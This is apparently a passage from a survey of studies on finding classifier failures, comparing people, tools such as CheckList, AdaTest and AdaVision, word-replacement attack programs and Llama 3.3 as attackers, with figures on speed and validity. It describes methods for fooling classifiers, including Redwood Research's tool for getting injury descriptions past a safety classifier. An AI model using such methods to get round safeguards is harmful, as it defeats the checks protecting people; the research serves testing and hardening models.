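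In the film review example, an attack replaced "haphazard" with "thoughtless", and the hypothesis is that criticism in uncommon words makes the classifier label a review positive. Suppose a tester collects 100 negative reviews that contain such words and that the classifier labels positive with high confidence. In one set of edits, she replaces the uncommon criticism with common words like "bad". In a control set, she changes the same number of other words in the same reviews. People who don't know which set a review came from confirm that every edited review is still negative.

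If the first set of edits corrects 60 of the 100 wrong labels and the control edits correct 15 (both numbers are invented), then about 45 of the errors depend on the uncommon words, provided the replacements changed nothing else of importance. If the control edits had also corrected 60, the errors would be fragile, and the uncommon words would not explain them. The tester can also run the test in reverse, by putting uncommon words of criticism into negative reviews that the classifier gets right and comparing the new errors with those from control edits. The 40 reviews that stayed wrong may have a different cause, or a second cause sufficient by itself. Removing both suspected properties together, and then each one alone, would show which explanation is right.

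## Studies of people searching with automated tools

Checking a cause in this way can take a person hours, and it requires a set of failures to start from. In several studies, people with an automated tool found about 1.5 to 10 times as many failures per minute as people without it. The gain was smallest where the comparison group had most of the same software. Comparisons between people and attack programs are harder to summarize, because people need far fewer queries to the classifier but much more time.

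### What counts as speed

Researchers have measured speed by failures found per hour, queries to the target classifier, and attempts (the versions of an input that an attacker submits). One attempt can involve hundreds of queries if a program tries alternatives in the background.

A developer may also want to know how long it takes to find the first failure, which can't be worked out from a rate. Suppose a tester finds nothing for 40 minutes, then notices that the classifier mishandles sarcasm and finds ten failures in the next 20 minutes. She averages one failure every six minutes, but the first took more than 40 minutes. The main results below are rates or counts of queries and attempts, so they are of little help in deciding how long a tester should search before giving up.

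### CheckList: a list of ideas without an attack

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, which gives testers a list of language skills to examine, such as handling negation, synonyms or the order of events. It also includes software that fills the gaps in templates. For example, a template with gaps for a negation, a positive verb and a thing produces "I didn't love the food" and many variants. CheckList helps people form and test hypotheses, but it is not an automated attack because it does not use the classifier's outputs to choose the next input.

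In the user study, 18 people with some training in language processing tested a version of BERT that judged whether two questions were duplicates. They had two hours, including instructions. Six worked unaided, six received the list of skills, and six received the list and the template software. The researchers counted a test as a bug if the participant who found the failure rated its severity at least 3 out of 5.

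| Average per participant | Unaided | List of skills | List and software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Skills tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs found | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The published claim of twice as many tests and almost three times as many bugs compares the first column with the last. But the list alone, which told people where to look, accounts for 3.3 of the 4.0 extra bugs. Adding the software multiplied the number of examples but raised the number of bugs only from 5.5 to 6.2, a difference that could easily be chance with only six people in each group.

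These bugs are closer to blind spots than the single errors that other studies count, because each one is a test of a whole kind of input. Someone who wrote none of the tests re-rated the bugs and reached nearly the same totals, so the self-ratings don't seem to have inflated the result.

### AdaTest: a language model proposes and a person sorts

*Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) describes AdaTest, which uses GPT-3 to write most of the tests, whereas CheckList relies on people to write them. A test is an input with an expected result. For example, a sentiment classifier should not label "I am a racial minority" negative. The user groups the tests into topics, such as statements about immigration.

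1. The program puts about seven tests from one topic into a prompt and asks GPT-3 for more like them. It tends to place the tests that the target fails, or nearly fails, at the end of the prompt, where they influence GPT-3 most.
2. It typically collects 25 to 150 proposals, runs them through the target and ranks them by how strongly the target fails.
3. The user reads only the top few. She accepts valid tests, rejects those with the wrong expectation and can start a new topic. "I'm tired of being silenced" is a negative statement, for example, so a classifier that labels it negative has made no mistake.
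4. The accepted tests go into the next prompt.

In this combined pipeline, the topic serves as a loose hypothesis and the ranking steers the search towards errors. One participant, for example, accepted a series of suggestions. The classifier gave "This is not good" a 0 probability of being positive. "I didn't think the pizza was any good" reached 0.28, "I didn't think the Thai escargot was good" reached 0.6, and "I didn't think the eggs were very good" reached 0.94. The last is a high-confidence error, and the series suggests a hypothesis about sentences that begin with "I didn't think".

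The claim that AdaTest makes people five to ten times more effective comes from two experiments. In the first, ten people with a background in machine learning tested a commercial sentiment classifier and GPT-2's sentence completions. Each person worked on four topics with both AdaTest and CheckList, for eight minutes at a time, and the researchers randomised the order of the tools. Participants found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. A participant found fewer with AdaTest only once, by a single test.

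Ribeiro and Lundberg built a matching interface for CheckList that showed the target's scores immediately, so convenience alone doesn't explain the difference. They excluded invalid tests and near-duplicates from the count, which avoids rewarding repetition but also removes much of what CheckList's templates are good at producing. They counted wrong answers regardless of the target's confidence, so the result is not a rate of high-confidence errors.

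The second experiment involved 24 people without technical training, half of them progressive and half conservative. They looked for acceptable political statements that the Perspective API would label toxic. For each topic they spent five minutes with a tool that updated the score as they typed, then ten minutes with AdaTest. They found about ten times as many failures per minute with AdaTest.

Because AdaTest always came second, practice may explain part of this gain. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice could account for a factor of at most 2.5, since participants improved by that much with the simpler tool between their first and second topics. Dividing 10 by 2.5 still leaves a factor of four. The longer session may also have helped AdaTest, since its suggestions improve with each failure a user accepts.

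The two figures also have different baselines, so they don't show that AdaTest helps beginners more than experts. Neither experiment tested GPT-3 without a person steering it. The researchers believe that GPT-3's exploration produced most of the gain for the non-experts. If that is right, the person contributed mainly by choosing topics and rejecting invalid tests. Measuring that contribution would require a comparison with people who only checked the labels afterwards.

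People were less reliable at checking when they wrote on behalf of another group. Participants also wrote statements for the opposite political side, and six other people judged whether they might post the statements written for their own side. They approved statements from people who shared their politics about twice as often as those from people pretending to. A tester who imitates another group may quickly find failures that matter little to that group.

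### Searching again after each repair

In AdaTest's second loop, the user repairs the target model by retraining it on the tests, then searches for new failures. This search matters because repairs often overcorrect. After the researchers trained a sentiment model to treat neutral statements about immigration as neutral, it began to label clear opinions such as "I oppose the Muslim ban" neutral too. Another round of testing exposed this error, and the next retraining corrected it.

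Ribeiro and Lundberg compared this procedure with retraining on CheckList examples. They tried to repair six weak topics in each of two models, one that detects duplicate questions and one that classifies sentiment. For each topic they used either 50 CheckList examples or the tests from about three to four rounds of AdaTest, an average of 42 tests for the duplicate-question model and 56 for the sentiment model. They then ran the full CheckList suites to see which topics had moved above or below an error rate of 20%.

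Retraining on CheckList examples often improved performance on one topic but worsened it on others, while retraining on AdaTest's examples rarely worsened it on any. Tests from only the first round of AdaTest also tended to worsen performance on other topics, so the repeated search seems to have helped in a way that varied examples alone did not. These losses are also evidence that retraining can create new weaknesses.

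The repairs carried over only partly to harder datasets. Accuracy on difficult question pairs rose from 44.4% to 53.8% with AdaTest and fell to 32.9% with CheckList, but random guessing between the two answers would score about 50%. On difficult sentiment examples, accuracy rose from 62.0% to 67.0% with AdaTest and to 63.0% with CheckList. Both methods lowered the question model's accuracy on ordinary data by a little under one percentage point.

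In one case study, a team at a large software company was building a classifier to find tasks in emails and meeting notes. The team had already used CheckList and written extra training data with GPT-3. Two members then searched with AdaTest for an hour, and one spent about three more hours on repairs. The team measured F1, a score that is high only if the classifier finds most of the tasks and raises few false alarms. On two new datasets, F1 was 65.6 and 66.0 with the earlier GPT-3 data, and 77.3 and 76.5 with the AdaTest data. This is only one team and one classifier, and the team had learned from its earlier efforts. Still, the AdaTest work took about five person-hours, while the earlier work was a long process with the same aim and the same language model.

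### AdaVision: feeding failures back into an image search

Much of AdaTest's advantage could come from having a language model write examples, whether or not it learns from earlier failures. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) separated these effects for images. Its tool, AdaVision, takes a description such as "stop sign" and uses CLIP to retrieve matching pictures from a collection of five billion. The user marks some of them as passed, failed or off-topic. AdaVision then forms a new query by combining the description with the features of the failed pictures, and small classifiers trained on the user's marks rank likely failures first. GPT-3 suggests other descriptions to try.

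Forty people with graduate training in a relevant field tested an image classifier, an object detector or an image captioning model. Each person completed two rounds in random order, one with AdaVision and one with the same image search but without suggestions or feedback from earlier failures. Each round lasted 15 to 20 minutes and covered a different category.

People found close to twice as many failures with the full version of AdaVision as without its adaptive features. They also found a wider range, which matters more for blind spots. With the adaptive features, 12 of the 40 people found at least two separate groups of failures, compared with one without them. The gain is smaller than AdaTest's, probably because the comparison group already had a powerful search engine and needed only to type a description.

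Gao, Ilharco and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions predicted failures on new pictures. They compared these descriptions with ones from Domino, a slice discovery tool that captions each group of errors without human help. For each description, they collected 50 new matching pictures and counted the failures.

| Average failure rate on new pictures | Large, accurate classifier | Older, weaker classifier |
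|---|---|---|
| Generic description of the object | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino, first captioning method | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino, second captioning method | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

Users had searched only for failures of the accurate classifier, so the results for the weaker one show that their descriptions transferred. The table excludes Domino captions that made no sense or missed the object entirely (62% with one captioning method and 33% with the other). Domino seems to fall short because a caption can accurately describe some errors without naming what caused them. For example, the accurate classifier failed on only 10% of new pictures that fitted "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom". AdaVision's users could notice such a problem during the search and change the description, but each session took about 20 minutes of their time, while Domino took none.

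The researchers retrained the accurate classifier on 600 pictures from AdaVision's topics. As a control, which Lippmann's team did not include, they separately retrained it on 600 ordinary pictures of the same objects. Accuracy on new pictures from the weak topics rose from 72.6% to 91.2% with the targeted pictures and to 82.5% with the ordinary ones, so more than half of the improvement required no knowledge of the failures. On five other test sets, accuracy for the same objects rose from 78.0% to 84.0% with the targeted pictures and to 82.1% with the ordinary ones.

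### Redwood Research's injury classifier

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports how long paid contractors took to find each failure in a classifier, before and after retraining. The classifier read three sentences of a story and a proposed fourth, and had to detect whether the fourth introduced an injury to a character. A failure was an injury that the classifier scored as safe.

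The contractors used a tool that splits a word-replacement attack between a program and a person. The tool highlights the words that most affect the classifier's score. When a contractor clicks on a word, a language model suggests plausible replacements, and the program sorts them by how much each one lowers the score. The contractor picks a replacement that keeps the injury in the story, or rewrites the text freely, and can submit the result once the score drops below 0.05. Other contractors then check that the text still describes an injury, which confirms that its correct label hasn't changed.

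The researchers retrained the classifier on successful attacks, a method called adversarial training. They used failures that people had written unaided, GPT-3 paraphrases of those failures, and failures made with the tool.

| Average minutes per failure (95% interval) | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 (16–24) | 13 (12–14) |
| After adversarial training | 44 (31–67) | 26 (24–29) |

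Contractors found failures about 1.5 times as fast with the tool against the original classifier, and 1.7 times as fast against the retrained one. Adversarial training roughly doubled the time per failure with or without the tool. The figures with the tool are total working time divided by the number of successes, so they do not show how long a contractor took to find her first failure. Even so, contractors with live scores averaged 13 minutes per failure, while Lippmann's crowdworkers had only about two minutes per text.

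Ziegler and colleagues ran one of the better tests of whether retraining makes a classifier harder to attack. They removed one ordinary training example for every attack they added, to keep the training set the same size. In the main test with the tool, they randomly assigned each contractor a classifier every day without telling her which one. Most of the texts that fooled the final classifier also fooled the earlier ones, so its remaining failures were probably old weaknesses rather than side effects of the retraining. However, the test did not include an attack method that was new to the classifier.

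The average time per failure also leaves out how serious the failures were. Contractors tended to submit borderline cases, especially against the retrained classifiers. One example was a hint that a character's father had died earlier. When the researchers themselves attacked the classifiers, they produced more direct injuries, partly because they searched differently. So a doubling of the contractors' time doesn't mean a determined attacker would need twice as long to find a serious failure.

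On ordinary stories, Ziegler and colleagues could not detect any benefit from adversarial training. With a threshold strict enough to reject about a quarter of the harmless texts, the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries both before and after the training. With so few misses, even a large improvement would have been hard to see.

### People against word-replacement programs

In the studies so far, people worked with programs, but *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) compares the two. In it, 43 crowdworkers tried to fool a film-review classifier by replacing single words without changing the meaning or the grammar. The interface highlighted influential words and showed the classifier's response after every change. Four attack programs ran on the same 170 reviews, and other people judged whether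 each altered review kept its sentiment.

The fourth column multiplies the two before it to estimate how often an attack produced a valid error.

| Attacker | Changed the label | Successes that kept the sentiment | Valid errors, estimated | Average queries per valid error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% | 10.9 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% | 515 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% | 293 |
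| Genetic search | 38.2% | 86% | 33% | 3,558 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 82% | 140,956 |

People succeeded about half the time, and their successes took very few queries. But they were the worst of the five at preserving the true label, which is surprising because preserving the label is what people are supposed to contribute to a combined pipeline. They may have softened the criticism slightly because that was the easiest way to follow the instructions and still fool the classifier. The person who wanted the attack to succeed also judged whether it was valid. Redwood's procedure avoids this conflict by having other people check the result.

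The figure of 10.9 queries omits those the program made to highlight influential words. The program replaced each word in turn and recorded the change in the classifier's confidence, so a review of 230 words needs about 230 queries before the person starts. Adding these brings the human total close to BAE's. The figure also covers only successful attacks, and unsuccessful ones took 17.5 queries on average.

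The programs are probably much faster than people. Participants took an average of 111 minutes over four reviews, or about 28 minutes each. At a success rate of 48.8%, that is nearly an hour for each changed label and more than an hour and a half for each valid error. These times vary enormously and may include breaks, and participants had to make at least 15 changes per review before moving on, but a computer can still send 515 short texts to a classifier of this size in far less time. The number of queries matters most when a service charges for each one, limits them or blocks users who send too many.

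Mozes and colleagues caution against directly comparing the success rates of people and programs, because people can't be expected to make thousands of changes to one review. They suggest limiting the programs to the same number of queries as people. With about 11 queries, TextFooler would not even finish ranking the words in most reviews.

### People against a language model

A language model can rewrite a whole statement, so it competes with people on more equal terms. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) compared people with Llama 3.3 as attackers of a classifier that labels personal stories true or deceptive. An attacker received one story and had up to ten attempts to make a true story look deceptive, or a deceptive one look true, while keeping its meaning. After each attempt, the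 attacker saw the classifier's label and confidence. After exclusions, 501 series of attempts remained.

| Attacker | True stories made to look deceptive | Deceptive stories made to look true | Accuracy after attack | AUC after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 52.2% | 52.7% | 48% | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.3 | 4.2% | 90.6% | 46% | 0.77 |

People lowered the classifier's AUC more than the language model did, but both lowered its accuracy to almost the same level. AUC here is the chance that a random true story scores higher than a random deceptive one, so it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose the classifier scores three true stories 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, and three rewritten deceptive stories 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60. It labels all six true, so half its labels are wrong, but its AUC is 1 because every true story scores higher than every deceptive one.

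Llama's rewrites similarly made nearly every story look true, but the rewritten true stories still tended to score higher. A developer who expected such rewrites could regain some accuracy by requiring a higher score before accepting a story as true, though this would also reject more genuine stories. People's rewrites raised some scores and lowered others, which mixed up the ranking, so a new threshold would recover less accuracy.

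The published starting AUC of 0.86 makes both attacks look weaker than they were, because it comes from ordinary test stories. The attackers received only stories that the classifier had labelled correctly with a confidence of at least 0.8. Every true story in that set scored above every deceptive one, so the AUC before the attacks was 1, and the attacks lowered it to 0.59 and 0.77.

People used 46% more attempts than Llama on average (4.45 compared with 3.04). But Pfründer and colleagues counted attempts up to the largest change in confidence, whether or not the label changed, so an attacker who achieves almost nothing can look efficient. When the task was to make true stories look deceptive, the number of attempts did not differ significantly (4.70 for people and 3.87 for Llama), though people succeeded about twelve times as often.

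The wording of the rewrites suggests why. When people wanted a story to look deceptive, they reduced sensory language and added words about thinking, and they did the opposite when they wanted it to look true. Theories of deception predict both changes. Llama shifted these features towards truthfulness whether it was meant to make the story look true or deceptive. So people seem to have had a usable hypothesis about the classifier, even if they could not have stated it.

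Much of Llama's success at making deceptive stories pass as true required no hypothesis. When the researchers told it only to paraphrase the stories, without mentioning deception, 35.4% passed. When they told it to fool the classifier, 53.8% passed on the first attempt. About two-thirds of the first-attempt success may therefore come from rewriting alone, or from choosing stories for which the classifier's confidence was unusually high.

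Validity is also less certain here than in a film review. Separate judges checked whether each rewrite fitted a three-sentence summary of the original story. After excluding 52 of Llama's series for cutting the text too much, the researchers discarded the 70 lowest-rated human rewrites and none of Llama's. Judges working from a summary can't tell whether an attacker added invented details to a true story. Such details would make the story partly false, so the classifier's answer would be harder to call an error.

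The results suggest dividing the work by the kind of error wanted. If 55% of the stories are deceptive, as in the set the attackers drew from, giving those to Llama and the true ones to people would succeed about 73% of the time, compared with slightly over half for either alone. Nobody tested this arrangement. Nor did anyone test having a person suggest what to change and Llama rewrite the story, which would show whether Llama failed because it picked the wrong changes or because it could not carry out the right ones.

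### Who searched, and which models they used

Familiarity with a task affects these results. In the CheckList study, only one of the 18 participants had worked with duplicate questions before, so the list of skills may have given them knowledge that a specialist already has. But the team behind a commercial sentiment classifier also found many previously unknown bugs in a five-hour CheckList session, with the researchers' help. General expertise did not guarantee success. Language researchers who tried Mozes and colleagues' word-replacement task changed the classifier's label less often than the crowdworkers did, perhaps because they applied the rules about meaning more strictly.

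Small samples matter less for the largest effects. Ten people are enough to detect a fivefold difference when almost every comparison goes in the same direction, but six per group are too few to separate the effect of CheckList's list from that of its software. A more basic limit is that Redwood's study, the film-review comparison and the deception study each used a single type of classifier trained for a single task. More participants would make the result for that classifier more precise, but wouldn't show whether it holds for others.

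The figures for AdaTest and AdaVision come from experiments with GPT-3 and target models from 2022 or earlier. A current language model would write fewer invalid tests and could probably do some of the sorting that AdaTest leaves to the user. Current classifiers may also have fewer simple failures, such as labelling "I really like this place" neutral. That would slow the search for people with and without tools, and the ratio between their speeds could rise or fall. AdaTest works best when the target nearly fails on some inputs, because the program can build on those. If near-failures become rare, AdaTest has little to guide its search, but a person writing tests unaided may find no failures.

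Redwood's classifier had 304 million parameters, and Ziegler and colleagues expect a larger model to avoid many of its mistakes. The times of 13 and 26 minutes measure how hard that classifier was to fool in 2022. A current safeguard could take far longer to fool or require different methods.

The deception study is the most recent, with human attacks from May 2026, but the language model it used, Llama 3.3, was no longer a leading one by then. The researchers chose Llama because it beat two other openly available models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3, in a trial of the same task in which none of the three saw examples of successful rewrites. The trial did not include the strongest commercial models, so their success rate at making true stories look deceptive may differ from Llama's 4.2%.
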